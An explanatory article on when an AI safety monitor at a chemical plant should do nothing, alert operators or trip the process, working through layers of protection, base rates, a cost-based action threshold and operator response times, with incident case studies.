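# When an AI safety monitor should act on its own and when it should alert people

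## What safety monitors, alarms and interlocks do

An AI safety monitor is a computer system that reads the sensors on a piece of equipment and uses a model learned from data to estimate whether a hazard is developing. A hazard is a potential source of harm to people, property or the environment. Engineers can fit such monitors to chemical plants, power grids, bridges and medical devices, most of which already have safeguards. These safeguards include alarms, which alert people, and interlocks, which automatically force or block an action when a set condition is met. A trip is an automatic shutdown or disconnection meant to bring the equipment to its safe state, the condition in which it can do no further harm. A train can reach its safe state by stopping, but a ventilator has no safe state while a patient depends on it to breathe.

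### The layers of protection

Engineers protect a hazardous installation with several safeguards in series, each backing up the one before it. An invented chemical reactor shows how they work together. Its figures, here and in later sections, are illustrative.

Operators slowly feed one chemical into a vessel that holds another, and the two react and give off heat. Water pumped through a jacket around the vessel carries the heat away and keeps the contents at 80°C until the pump fails.

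The ordinary controller responds first. It reads the temperature and adjusts the cooling valve all day. Now it opens the valve fully, but this has no effect because no water is flowing.

Six minutes after the pump fails, the temperature reaches 90°C and an alarm sounds. The operator can start a standby pump or stop the feed. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) expects every safety alarm to have a written response procedure that is simple, obvious and always the same.

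The automatic shutdown system, which engineers call a safety instrumented system, trips the reactor at twelve minutes and 105°C. It has its own temperature sensor, logic unit and valves, so that a fault in the ordinary controller does not disable it. It closes the feed valve and opens an emergency water supply. HSE classes closing a valve as a passive measure and emergency cooling as an active one. The cooling has to keep running to keep the reactor safe, so it depends on power and water that the same accident may have cut off.

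If the trip fails too, a relief valve still provides physical protection. The pressure opens it at eighteen minutes, with no need for electronics or a person. Without the valve, the vessel would burst at about twenty minutes.

Real reactors have failed on much the same timescale. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), a report by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), describes a plant in Jacksonville, Florida, that lost its cooling in December 2007. At 1:23 pm the process operator had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem. Ten minutes later the reactor burst and killed four people. A single stuck valve or blocked pipe could disable the cooling system, and the operating procedures no longer included emergency instructions for a loss of cooling. The reactor had a rupture disc, a plate that breaks to release pressure, but it was set to break only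 at 400 pounds per square inch. The CSB concluded that a disc set at 75 would probably have vented the reaction in time. At 400, a second and far more violent reaction was already possible, and once that began, probably no disc of any size could have saved the reactor.

The CSB's *Fatal Runaway Reaction and Explosion at Givaudan Sense Colour / D.D. Williamson* (2026) describes a reactor explosion in Louisville, Kentucky, that happened even though several layers of protection responded. At 2:39 pm on November 12, 2024, a vent valve on a reactor making caramel colouring closed without a command and did not open when the controller commanded it to. The controller later shut off the steam and turned on cooling water. A technician tried to move the valve with a wrench. The relief system opened at 2:54, and three minutes later the reactor exploded, killing two people. The relief system would have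 had to be four times larger to prevent the explosion. The plant's procedures required evacuation once the reactor passed its safe operating limits, but no alarm was set at those limits, and the company had not trained staff adequately on them. The staff stayed to look for the fault.

### How often a layer fails

For a safeguard needed once a year or less, engineers state reliability as a probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it does not work when the hazard arrives. The international standard IEC 61508 sorts automatic protective functions into four bands of this probability, called safety integrity levels (SILs). A SIL 1 function fails between 1 time in 10 and 1 time in 100. Each further level is ten times stricter, so a SIL 4 function fails between 1 time in 10,000 and 1 time in 100,000.

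HSE assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to take the right action 1 time in 10, and the lowest failure rate it accepts is 1 in 100. According to HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that wants to claim more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and the person answering it has to manage the two together as a safety instrumented system.

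A safety integrity level (SIL) covers only failures to act. It does not limit spurious trips, which happen when no hazard is present, so a plant has to set that limit separately. Spurious trips matter because a shutdown interrupts production and makes a chemical plant stop and restart, which is when accidents concentrate (Alhazmi, 2026, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*).

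When layers of protection fail independently, the probability that they all fail is the product of their individual failure probabilities. Suppose the invented reactor runs 500 batches a year and loses cooling in one batch out of 1,000, or about once every two years. If the operator fails 1 time in 10, the trip 1 time in 100 and the relief valve 1 time in 100, all three fail together in one cooling loss out of 100,000, so the vessel bursts on average once every 200,000 years.

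That number is only as reliable as the figures that went into it. The arithmetic is the core of a method called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA, which Bridges and Dowell originated. *Key Issues after 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) lists the ways companies misuse it. Many relief valves, for example, have isolation valves beside them for maintenance, and several companies found that staff had left those closed 1 to 4 per cent of the time, even when a tag certified that they were open. The committee behind the industry's guidelines therefore set the failure probability of such a relief valve at 1 in 10 until a site can prove better. This brings the figure for the invented reactor down to once in 20,000 years. Companies can overrate shutdown systems too. A function that reaches SIL 3 when only its instruments are counted may perform at SIL 1 once the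 analyst includes the times somebody leaves it in bypass.

The multiplication also requires that the layers fail independently. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count any one work group, such as an operating shift, only once in a scenario. An AI monitor that alerts the same operator who would answer the 90°C alarm therefore gives an existing layer more time rather than adding a new one. A monitor that takes its temperature reading from the trip's own sensor will be wrong whenever that sensor is wrong, so it can't back up the trip when the sensor fails.

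### Right and wrong alarms

In any period that a monitor examines, the hazard is either present or absent, and the monitor either reports it or does not. That makes four outcomes. Suppose the reactor's monitor detects nine cooling losses out of ten and wrongly reports one in 1 per cent of normal batches. Over 10,000 batches, or twenty years, the results look like this:

| | Cooling lost (10 batches) | Cooling normal (9,990 batches) |
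|---|---|---|
| **Monitor reports a hazard** | 9 correct alarms | about 100 false alarms |
| **Monitor reports nothing** | 1 missed alarm | about 9,890 correct silences |

Only 9 of the 109 alarms, or one in twelve, are real, although the monitor is right in 99 per cent of batches. This is because the base rate, the share of all monitored periods in which the hazard occurs, is only 1 in 1,000. Normal batches are so numerous that even a small error rate among them produces more alarms than the real failures do. Serious hazards are nearly always rare, so most safety monitors have some version of this problem. Five false alarms a year may be bearable if each one only makes an operator look at a screen, but less so if each one trips the reactor.

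### What changes when the model is learned

A conventional alarm or trip compares a measurement with a fixed limit. A learned model can combine many measurements to detect a fault before any of them crosses a limit. Two minutes after the pump fails, the invented reactor is at 82°C, well within its normal range. But the cooling valve is opening wider while the water leaving the jacket gets hotter, a combination that does not occur in normal running. A monitor trained on past batches can report a probable loss of cooling at that point, four minutes before the alarm.

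The Louisville explosion suggests that such patterns exist in real plants. The facility recorded no data on the vent valve's actual position, but investigators inferred that the valve had closed. Part of their evidence was a drop in temperature at the scrubber, a gas-cleaning unit downstream, which cooled when hot vapour stopped arriving. A monitor that compared the scrubber's temperature with the command sent to the valve could in principle have caught the contradiction at the time. But this is hindsight, and it doesn't show how many false alarms the same monitor would have raised on ordinary days.

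Learned models gain this sensitivity, but their errors are harder to bound. An engineer can list the ways a fixed temperature trip fails, such as a low sensor reading, a stuck relay or a jammed valve, and each has a measured failure rate. A learned model can also fail because a situation differs from its training data in a way nobody thought of. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report from the two main international standards bodies, warns that training can overemphasise common data and overlook extreme but critical conditions. A safety monitor exists to detect those conditions. More data would help, but *Failure Detection in Chemical Processes Using Symbolic Machine Learning* (2026) describes real failure data as hard to obtain and sparse where they exist.

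A model's errors can also change over time. A limit of 105°C stays fixed, even if its sensor needs recalibrating, but a model trained on last year's batches may become less accurate when the plant changes its raw materials or scale builds up in the cooling jacket. Engineers call this drift. According to ISO/IEC, a model that keeps learning in service also moves away from the behaviour that engineers tested.

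ISO/IEC found in 2024 that the mature safety standards did not cover AI, and that some expressly forbade it. A fuller specification is being developed, but in April 2026 Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft.

None of this rules out learned models, because the fixed limits and tired operators they would assist also fail. *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* (2025) sensibly proposes weighing the expected harm from a model's wrong outputs against its benefits, while also counting the risk of existing practice. ALARP stands for "as low as reasonably practicable", the test that British safety law applies to industrial risk.

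### Small classifiers and language-model agents

The term "AI monitor" covers two kinds of system. One is a small classifier that runs inside a controller or device. It takes a fixed set of sensor readings and returns a category or probability, usually within a fraction of a second. Engineers can test it on thousands of recorded episodes and count its mistakes. The other is an agent built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots. An agent supervising a plant reads alarms, trends and written procedures, forms a diagnosis and chooses among many possible actions.

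*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight partner agencies, lists small predictive models in local controllers among the established and potential uses of AI, for instance to detect anomalies or maintain a known safe state. But it places language models mostly in business networks, away from the machinery, and advises that they "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

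Later research goes further than that advice and addresses the gap between the alarm and the trip, where plants now rely on operators. In *OperAItor* (2026), a simulated plant with 22 alarms and 11 independent safety functions stopped in 18 of 20 fault scenarios when no agent intervened. In *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026), the agent proposes recovery actions, and a separate program checks each one before anything in the plant moves.

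Alhazmi tested an agent under similar restrictions on a standard simulated chemical plant. Under ordinary control alone, the plant tripped in 15 of 39 episodes. With the agent supervising, it stayed within its limits in all 39. This is a strong result, but a fixed table of rules with the same information and checks also kept the plant within limits. The agent was better at diagnosis, identifying the cause in all 15 dangerous episodes, while the table did so in 2. The 15 dangerous episodes are too few to show that an agent could do the job of the shutdown system. Even if they were a fair sample of real faults, 15 successes in 15 attempts would be compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a failure rate as high as 18 per cent, which is outside even SIL 1.

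The two kinds of system also differ in speed. In one decision that Alhazmi describes in detail, the agent acts about three minutes after the alarm. In the invented reactor, the trip comes about six minutes after the alarm.

### Doing nothing, alerting and acting

A monitor that detects a possible hazard can do nothing, alert people or act. Two minutes after the pump fails, the reactor's monitor can leave the event to the alarm at six minutes and the automatic trip at twelve. It can alert the operator, who then has ten minutes before the trip instead of six. Or it can close the feed valve or trip the reactor itself. Acting gains ten minutes on the automatic trip if the cooling has failed, but may ruin a good batch if it has not. Which option does the least harm on average depends on how probable the failure is and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

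## Calculating when acting costs less than alerting

Six quantities determine which of the three options has the lowest average cost. Let *p* be the probability that a real hazard is present, given the monitor's measurements. *L* is the loss if nothing stops a real hazard, *S* is the cost of a trip, and *a* is the cost of an alert, which is mostly the operator's time. An alerted person stops a real hazard in time with probability *r* and trips the plant on a false alarm with probability *w*. The derivation assumes that a trip always works.

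### The action threshold

Each option has an expected cost, which is its average cost over many identical occasions.

| Option | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Do nothing | *pL* |
| Act | *S* |
| Alert | *a* + *prS* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L* + (1 − *p*)*wS* |

Doing nothing costs *L* if the hazard is real. Acting costs one trip whether or not the hazard is real. Alerting always costs *a*, plus any cost that results from the operator's response. If the hazard is real, the plant also pays for a trip when the operator responds in time, or loses *L* when the operator is too late. If there is no hazard, the plant also pays for a trip when the operator believes the false alarm and shuts down.

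Acting is cheaper than alerting when *S* is smaller than the last line of the table. Collecting the terms that contain *p* on one side gives

*p* [(1 − *r*)*L* + (*r* − *w*)*S*] > *S*(1 − *w*) − *a*

The bracket is positive as long as *L* is larger than *S*, so dividing by it gives the action threshold:

*p* > [*S*(1 − *w*) − *a*] / [(1 − *r*)*L* + (*r* − *w*)*S*]

The same steps show that alerting is cheaper than doing nothing when *p* > (*a* + *wS*) / [*r*(*L* − *S*) + *wS*].

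The action threshold depends on the extra cost of each mistake. Tripping when there is no hazard costs *S*(1 − *w*) − *a* more than alerting. Alerting when the hazard is real costs, on average, *a* + (1 − *r*)(*L* − *S*) more than tripping at once. If the second extra cost is β times the first, the threshold is 1/(1 + β). *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) derives this formula for a different problem, whether a donated kidney should stay in the normal allocation sequence.

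### The reactor's numbers

For the invented reactor, we assume that a burst vessel costs $50 million, a trip $500,000 and an alert $1,000, and that the operator trips the plant on 5 per cent of false alarms. We leave out the automatic trip and the relief valve for now, so only the monitor and the operator can prevent the burst.

| Chance that the operator stops a real hazard in time (*r*) | Alert when *p* is above | Trip when *p* is above |
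|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.10% | 1.9% |
| 90% | 0.06% | 8.7% |
| 99% | 0.05% | 49% |

At *r* = 0.9, a needless trip costs $474,000 more than a needless alert, and alerting to a real hazard costs about $4.95 million more than tripping. The second difference is 10.4 times the first, so tripping has the lower expected cost when the probability of a real hazard is above about 1/11.4, or 8.7 per cent.

The threshold is very sensitive to the operator's reliability, *r*. Raising *r* from 90 to 99 per cent cuts the operator's failures tenfold, and each failure costs $50 million. By comparison, raising *w* from 5 to 20 per cent only lowers the threshold from 8.7 to 7.5 per cent. A plant that takes *r* from the job description, without measuring how people respond, is guessing at the number that largely determines whether the monitor should act or alert.

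An alert is worth sending only if the operator can tell real hazards from false ones. With these costs, *r* has to be at least 5.2 per cent, barely above *w*. If *r* is lower, the monitor should trip when the probability of a hazard is above *S*/*L*, or 1 per cent, and stay silent when it is below.

The formula also counts the cost of a full trip whenever the operator succeeds, which overstates the cost of alerting if the operator can simply start the standby pump. If that repair costs nothing, the threshold at *r* = 0.9 rises only from 8.7 to 9.5 per cent, but at *r* = 0.99 it rises from 49 to 99.8 per cent, so a monitor should almost never pre-empt a very reliable operator who has a cheap remedy.

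If the automatic trip is restored and works 99 times in 100, most hazards that the operator misses end in an ordinary trip at twelve minutes. The average loss then falls from $50 million to just under $1 million, even without the relief valve. At *r* = 0.9, the monitor should alert only above 5.5 per cent and trip only above 90 per cent. Giving a monitor the authority to trip is most useful where no reliable interlock backs it up, or where the interlock would act too late.

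Some designers set fixed confidence thresholds instead of calculating costs. *Autonomous Edge-Deployed AI Agents for Electric Vehicle Charging Infrastructure Management* (2026) lets an agent carry out a repair alone at a confidence of 0.90 or more, makes it wait for approval between 0.70 and 0.85, and bars some safety-critical actions at any confidence. Fixed tiers are easy to audit and may suit repairs whose costs are all similar, but they would work badly for the reactor. Without the automatic trip, and at *r* = 0.9, a monitor that had to be 90 per cent sure of a hazard before acting would only send an alert at 50 per cent, at an expected cost of $2.7 million, while a trip would cost $500,000.

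### Whose losses, and at what price

*L* and *S* add together losses that fall on different people. The company pays for a spurious trip, while workers and neighbours bear much of the harm from an explosion. Suppose, again without the automatic trip, that the company would pay only $10 million of the $50 million. If it counts only its own losses, its threshold at *r* = 0.9 rises from 8.7 to 33 per cent. It will then leave the decision to the operator in many cases where counting everyone's losses would justify a trip.

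Counting every loss, whoever bears it, corrects that error. The result can still be unfair, because the total can be low even when one shift faces nearly all of the danger. A separate limit on the risk to any one person addresses this directly.

Any threshold implies a price on deaths, though many people also object to setting one. At *r* = 0.9, a plant that will not let its monitor trip below 50 per cent is behaving as if a burst vessel cost $5.2 million. If the explosion would kill four people, that is at most $1.3 million per death, and less once damage to the building and equipment is counted. Working backwards like this at least lets managers see what price they have accepted.

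Analysts can also put off setting a price on a life. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) compares what each policy costs to run with its expected loss, and discards any policy if another is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. An analyst could measure that loss in expected deaths instead of dollars. Somebody still has to choose among the remaining policies, but the analyst no longer makes that choice unnoticed by setting a price.

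### From an alarm to a probability

The thresholds apply to *p*, which depends on how common the hazard is as well as how accurate the alarm is. A cooling loss happens in one batch out of 1,000, so if the monitor examines each batch in ten periods, it occurs in one period out of 10,000. Suppose the monitor detects 99 per cent of real hazards and gives a false alarm in 1 per cent of normal periods. A million periods then contain 100 hazards, which produce 99 alarms, and 999,900 normal periods, which produce 9,999. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, so the chance that an alarm signals a real hazard is 0.98 per cent. At *r* = 0.9, that is well above the threshold for alerting and well below the threshold for tripping.

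A second alarm, if it is fully independent of the first and has the same detection and false-alarm rates, raises the probability of a real hazard to about 49.5 per cent. That is just enough to justify a trip even if the operator is 99 per cent reliable. Each alarm multiplies the odds of a real hazard by 99, which is the detection rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The odds start at 1 to 9,999, rise to 1 to 101 after one alarm, and are almost even after two.

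This result does not hold when sensors share a fault. Scale in the cooling jacket, a failing power supply or a badly calibrated reference can make two monitors wrong at once. If only a tenth of each monitor's false alarms come from a cause that triggers both, two alarms mean an 8.3 per cent chance of a real hazard, and the right response at *r* = 0.9 is again to alert. If half do, the chance is 1.9 per cent. A designer who wants the system to trip when sensors agree needs to know how often they are wrong together, which cannot be worked out from each sensor's accuracy alone.

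*Human-Automation Interaction Failures and Lessons Learned*, a review of 38 failures and of research on human judgement, lists several ways people misjudge probabilities: they neglect base rates, treat highly correlated events as independent, and treat very small probabilities as roughly equal even when they differ a thousandfold. These biases are a good reason to calculate *p* from records instead of asking an experienced engineer to estimate it.

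The operator and the monitor can also base their judgements on the same information. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models people who overlook this overlap. When the overlap is severe, the AI's advice adds little new information and can even make the person's decisions worse, so in the model it is best to rely on the AI alone as soon as it is more capable than the person. At the reactor, an operator who confirms an alarm by reading the thermometer that triggered it adds no information. The check would be useful if the operator read a separate flow meter on the cooling water.

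If the monitor is an agent built on a language model, its mistakes may also come in clusters. Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, examined 163 recorded sessions of coding agents and found that a model predicted later errors better when it took account of recent ones. The labels were provisional and the study did not cover plant monitors, but the result is a reason to give less weight to a second report from an agent that has just made a mistake. Drift causes a similar problem. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) assumes in its cost model that the same reported score carries a higher risk of error once a system has degraded. A stated probability of 8 per cent is useful in the formula only if measurement confirms that about 8 in 100 such reports are real.

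A low base rate also affects the person who answers the alarms. In a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), Raja Parasuraman and P. A. Hancock analysed a car's collision warning that detected 99.23 per cent of impending collisions and gave false alarms 0.5 per cent of the time. One alarm in six was real at a base rate of one in 1,000, and one in 50 at a base rate of one in 10,000. They argued that more than half of all alarms should be real, because people respond less often and more slowly when an alarm is unlikely to be real.

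This is hard to reconcile with a formula under which the reactor's monitor should alert at 0.06 per cent, when about 1,700 alerts could be false for each real one. The formula treats *r* as fixed, but *r* depends on how many alerts the monitor sends. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a human reviewer who becomes less reliable as alerts accumulate, so the best threshold also depends on the number of alerts. If a plant's monitor alerts at 0.06 per cent, *r* may fall from 0.9 to 0.5, and the monitor should then trip the reactor at 1.9 per cent. Designers should treat the lower threshold as a minimum and set the actual alert threshold by how many alerts an operator can take seriously.

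### Choosing between a person and a machine in advance

The threshold determines what to do about one possible hazard, but a designer often also has to decide whether a person or a machine should do the whole job of detecting a failure. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes making this choice by expected value. The calculation uses the prior probability of failure, the probabilities that the human and the automation will each miss a failure or raise a false alarm, and the gains and losses from correct and incorrect decisions. Designers can also use it to compare one form of automation with another.

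Suppose the machine monitoring the reactor misses 1 per cent of hazards and gives false alarms in 1 per cent of normal periods, while a person watching the same instruments misses 10 per cent and gives false alarms in 0.1 per cent. Either one trips the plant on detecting a hazard. A miss costs $49.5 million more than a trip, and a false alarm costs $500,000. Compared with the person, the machine saves an average of 0.09 × $49.5 million, or about $4.5 million, per hazard, but loses 0.009 × $500,000, or $4,500, per normal period. The machine is therefore the better choice only if hazards occur in more than about one period in 1,000.

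So the more sensitive detector can be the worse choice simply because the hazard is rare. Similarly, in tests where robots performed well, *RESCUE* (2026) found no evidence that any of its monitors cost less than never intervening.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method is most useful early on, when a designer is still dividing up the work and knows only average error rates. It is less useful for a plant where the machine detects and the person decides, because the result depends on how well the two work together. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discussed criteria other than expected value, and the choice of criterion can change the answer. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a simulation of a burst steam-generator tube in a nuclear reactor. Automation that gave the operator a limited time to veto each action finished the procedure soonest on average. Automation that acted first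 and then informed the operator put the least load on the operator.

### Warning a driver or braking the car

In *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems*, Inagaki and Sheridan (2012) examined the choice between alerting and acting when seconds matter. In their hypothetical example, a car's computer detects that the vehicle ahead is slowing sharply and that the driver has not braked. The computer can warn the driver, which they call support by warning, or apply the brakes, which they call support by action.

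Either way the computer has to make two judgements, and both can be wrong. In a simpler notation than theirs, let *d* be the chance that it recognises an unsafe situation and *f* the chance that it mistakes a safe one for unsafe. Let *b* be the chance that it correctly finds the driver not braking and *m* the chance that it overlooks braking that is already under way. The driver responds to a warning in time with probability *r*. If the two judgements fail independently, the probabilities are:

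| Situation and result | Support by warning | Support by action |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe, driver not braking: accident prevented | *d* × *b* × *r* | *d* × *b* |
| Unsafe, driver already braking: unnecessary support | *d* × *m* | *d* × *m* |
| Safe, driver not braking: wrong support | *f* × *b* | *f* × *b* |

Braking prevents at least as many accidents as warning, because *r* cannot exceed 1. Wrong support is equally likely either way, but it does more harm as an action, since the car behind may run into one that brakes for no reason. The equations show how often each error occurs but not how much harm it does, so they don't by themselves show that braking is better overall. To judge that, an analyst has to substitute the harm from needless braking for *S* and the harm from a crash for *L*.

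Inagaki and Sheridan also considered letting the computer wait for more evidence before it decides. Waiting lowers *f*, which helps automatic braking, but it leaves the driver less time to react to a warning. The same conflict arises in a plant, where a monitor that waits for certainty before it alerts anyone leaves the operator less time to respond.

Their other case is a driver about to change lanes into the path of a faster car. The computer can warn the driver, stiffen the steering wheel but let the driver push through ("soft protection"), or briefly ignore the steering ("hard protection"). If *c* is the chance that the computer detects the intended lane change, and *d* is again the chance that it recognises the danger, hard protection prevents the accident with probability *c* × *d*. For a warning or soft protection, the probability is *c* × *d* multiplied by the chance that the driver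 gives up the manoeuvre.

If the lane change was safe, hard protection prevents it, soft protection makes it take more effort, and a warning only annoys the driver. But if the driver never intended to change lanes, a false warning is still annoying, while the driver won't notice a silently stiffened wheel because they aren't turning it. In that case, a false action does less harm than a false alert. When *S* is smaller than *a*, the numerator of the threshold fraction is negative, and acting does less expected harm than alerting at any probability.

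Inagaki and Sheridan used these cases to argue against a principle of human-centred automation, that the human must always have final authority over the machine. The 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control "in all circumstances". If that means the human must always be in control, they argued, it rules out automatic braking, even though braking prevents accidents that a warning would not. Giving a person full authority does not give them the time or attention to use it, and may only determine who is blamed. In an example from Inagaki's earlier chapter, pilots whose engine fails during take-off have one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether to stop and begin stopping.

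The argument shows that "always" is wrong, but not how often a machine should take over, which still depends on *p*, *r* and the costs. People also seem to object to some kinds of machine authority more than others. In driving-simulator experiments that Inagaki and Sheridan cite, drivers readily accepted automatic braking but did not fully accept hard protection, although it prevented more accidents than warnings did. The computer never made a mistake in those experiments, so the drivers were not reacting to errors. Inagaki and Sheridan conjecture that people accept a machine that does what they failed to do and resist one that stops them from doing what they want. They suggest letting the human take authority back when necessary. In some combat aircraft, the computer instead warns the pilot first of a collision with the ground and pulls up by itself only if the pilot does not respond.

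A company can also give an operator final authority and gain very little human control. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) analyses a control room where an alert indicates that a milk container is empty and ready for cleaning. After an alert, the container is empty with probability 0.99997 if the operator also thinks so. The expected cost of going to inspect it is about 750 shekels, while that of starting the cleaning is less than one. The operator should comply even when the alert looks wrong, and the study's measure of human responsibility in that case is zero.

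### Catastrophic losses and unknown probabilities

Expected cost is a sensible guide to losses that recur often enough to average out, as those from spurious trips do but those from burst vessels do not. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) calls expected performance "a weak guide" in high-stakes settings, because rare conditions can account for most of the harm. An average loss of about $50 million could describe an accident that always costs that much, or one that costs $20 million 99 times in 100 and $3 billion the other time. The threshold for acting is the same in both cases, even though a $3 billion accident might put the company out of business.

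The plant could instead set a fixed risk limit, such as requiring that no alert leave more than a 0.1 per cent chance of a real hazard that the operator fails to stop. That chance is *p*(1 − *r*), so at *r* = 0.9 the monitor has to trip when *p* is above 1 per cent instead of 8.7 per cent. The limit doesn't require a figure for *L*, which is a great advantage when nobody can agree on one. It still requires *p* and *r*, and it causes more spurious trips. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that a checker that rejects everything detects every error. Similarly, a monitor that always tripped would meet any limit on missed hazards, so the plant also needs a limit on spurious trips.

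When the probabilities are uncertain, Dai and colleagues recommend using a range of plausible values and judging each option by its worst case. Suppose an alarm has *p* = 5 per cent and the operator's *r* could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.99. Alerting then has an expected cost of between $75,000 and $1.3 million, while tripping costs $500,000 whatever the value of *r*, so the worst-case rule favours tripping. But this treats the cost of a trip as known. Shutdowns can go wrong too, so giving *r* a range and *S* a single figure biases the comparison towards tripping.

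Testing a range of values is more modest than estimating one precisely, and it is often enough. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* fixed seven values of β in advance, from 0.1 to 9, which move its threshold from 91 per cent down to 10. For the reactor, the value to vary is *r*, the share of real hazards that operators stop in time. After a single alarm, the probability of a real hazard is 0.98 per cent, and alerting is the best option for any *r* above about 5 per cent, so the plant needs no precise estimate. After two independent alarms, the probability is 49.5 per cent, and the monitor should trip the reactor unless *r* is above 99 per cent. At a probability of 5 per cent, the monitor should alert if *r* is above 82 per cent and trip the reactor if it is below.

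## Estimating whether people will respond in time

The threshold for tripping depends heavily on *r*, the chance that an alerted person stops a real hazard in time. If the vessel would burst before even an excellent operator could act, *r* is zero, so the estimate starts with the time available.

### The time budget

Without intervention, the vessel bursts twenty minutes after the pump fails. Suppose that emergency cooling takes four minutes to stop the temperature rising, and that engineers keep three minutes in reserve because some batches heat faster than others. That leaves 20 − 4 − 3 = 13 minutes to notice the problem, diagnose it, decide what to do and act.

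The operator has 11 of the 13 minutes to respond, because the monitor needs two minutes of readings before it can report anything. Without the monitor, the operator learns of the failure from the 90°C alarm at six minutes and has seven minutes left. An operator who needs nine minutes would therefore succeed only with the monitor.

*Proven Approaches to Ensuring Operators Can Respond to Critical Process Deviations* (Bridges, 2017) gives stricter rules of thumb. Operators should need no more than half of the time between the alert and the accident. They should have more than five minutes if they can do everything from the control room, and more than ten if somebody has to go out into the plant. The reactor's alert comes 18 minutes before the burst, and half of that is nine minutes, which is enough to start a standby pump from the control room but not to send someone to open a valve by hand.

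Much of the time goes on working out what is wrong. Bridges allows five minutes for a decision when the signal is unambiguous and the process simple, and ten when the operator has to deduce the cause. Both figures assume a written troubleshooting guide. If noticing the alert takes one minute and starting the pump takes two, the wording of the alert decides whether the response fits:

| Minutes needed | Alert names the failed pump | Alert reports only an anomaly |
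|---|---|---|
| Notice | 1 | 1 |
| Decide | 5 | 10 |
| Act | 2 | 2 |
| **Total** | **8** | **13** |

Both limits allow eight minutes but not 13. The time gained when a learned model detects a fault early can therefore be lost if the model reports an abnormal pattern without a probable cause.

Engineers can also start from the time people need to respond and set the alert early enough to allow it. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission describes a reactor where operators had to carry out more than ten manual actions after a water tank's low-level alarm. The designers set the alarm level to give them a certain amount of time. A plant can do the same with an AI monitor by lowering its alert threshold, but this will cause more false alarms.

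### The nuclear thirty-minute rule

In its guide *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation expects a new nuclear plant's safety systems to start automatically for any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. Operators should not need to intervene during the first half hour of an accident.

ONR measures the time from when the control room receives an indication that a safety system is needed, while the association of western European nuclear regulators measures it from the initiating event. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives minimum times of 30 minutes for actions in the control room and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant, but these are only examples, and a designer must justify the times used for the particular reactor. Even after the minimum time has passed, an analyst may count on the operators only if their procedures,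 training, working conditions and access to information make the action possible.

The 30 minutes is a design rule that requires engineers to install equipment large enough to work unaided. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when they face many alarms and do not yet understand the situation. ONR acknowledges that the figure does not come from a systematic analysis of how long operators need.

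The rule therefore does not show that *r* is zero for 29 minutes. When analysts estimate the probability of an accident, rather than check a design against the rule, ONR asks for a best estimate of the operator's timing. The threshold calculation also requires a best estimate.

ONR accepts shorter times for some simple tasks. A crane driver, for example, might receive credit for acting in much less than 30 minutes, because the driver is already controlling the load, can recognise the few possible faults, and always responds by stopping the crane. The reactor's operator is closer to the crane driver if the alert names the pump and the response is always to start the standby. If the alert could have a dozen causes, the operator's task is closer to that of an operator in a nuclear control room.

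The rule still allows people to act early. Operators should be able to start a safety system by hand before it starts automatically, or restore one that has failed, but not disable one that is responding correctly. The same arrangement makes sense for an AI monitor's alerts, because an early response can then help without safety depending on it.

The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019) gives methods for calculating, validating and tracking how long these actions take.

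### Credit for answering an alarm

Process-safety practice gives operators more credit. HSE allows a tenfold credit for answering an alarm, so the same 11 minutes could justify an *r* of 0.9, while the nuclear rule would give the reactor's operator no credit. This is partly because power reactors are complex and their faults can be hard to diagnose.

The tenfold credit covers the whole chain, including the sensor, the alarm, the person and the equipment they operate. If an alert reaches the reactor's operator 98 per cent of the time, the operator responds correctly 92 per cent of the time and the standby pump starts 98 per cent of the time, then *r* is 88 per cent. The industry body EEMUA also includes the operator's action in its definition of a safety related alarm, which is one that a plant relies on for more than a tenfold reduction.

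Bridges would not allow even the tenfold credit for the reactor on expert judgement alone, because the operator has less than 15 minutes to respond. His method requires a calculation or test data in that case, and also when there are no explicit instructions, when the response needs several people, or when nothing shows the operator whether the action is working.

The calculation starts from an error rate of 0.0008, for a task that people practise several times a day, and multiplies it by factors for poor conditions. In Bridges' example, slight fatigue doubles the rate, the lack of a standard for spoken communication triples it, and practising only twice a year multiplies it by 16.5. The resulting failure rate is 7.9 per cent, so *r* is about 92 per cent. Monthly practice would cut the failure rate to about 3 per cent. If the operator still practised twice a year but had only about two-thirds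 of the time the task normally takes, the method would multiply the failure rate by ten, and *r* would fall to 21 per cent.

These multipliers simplify a method developed for nuclear plants, and choosing among them takes judgement, so the second digit of 7.9 means little. The calculation is more useful for showing which conditions matter most. Bridges prefers to test operators directly, which he says takes about as long as the calculation.

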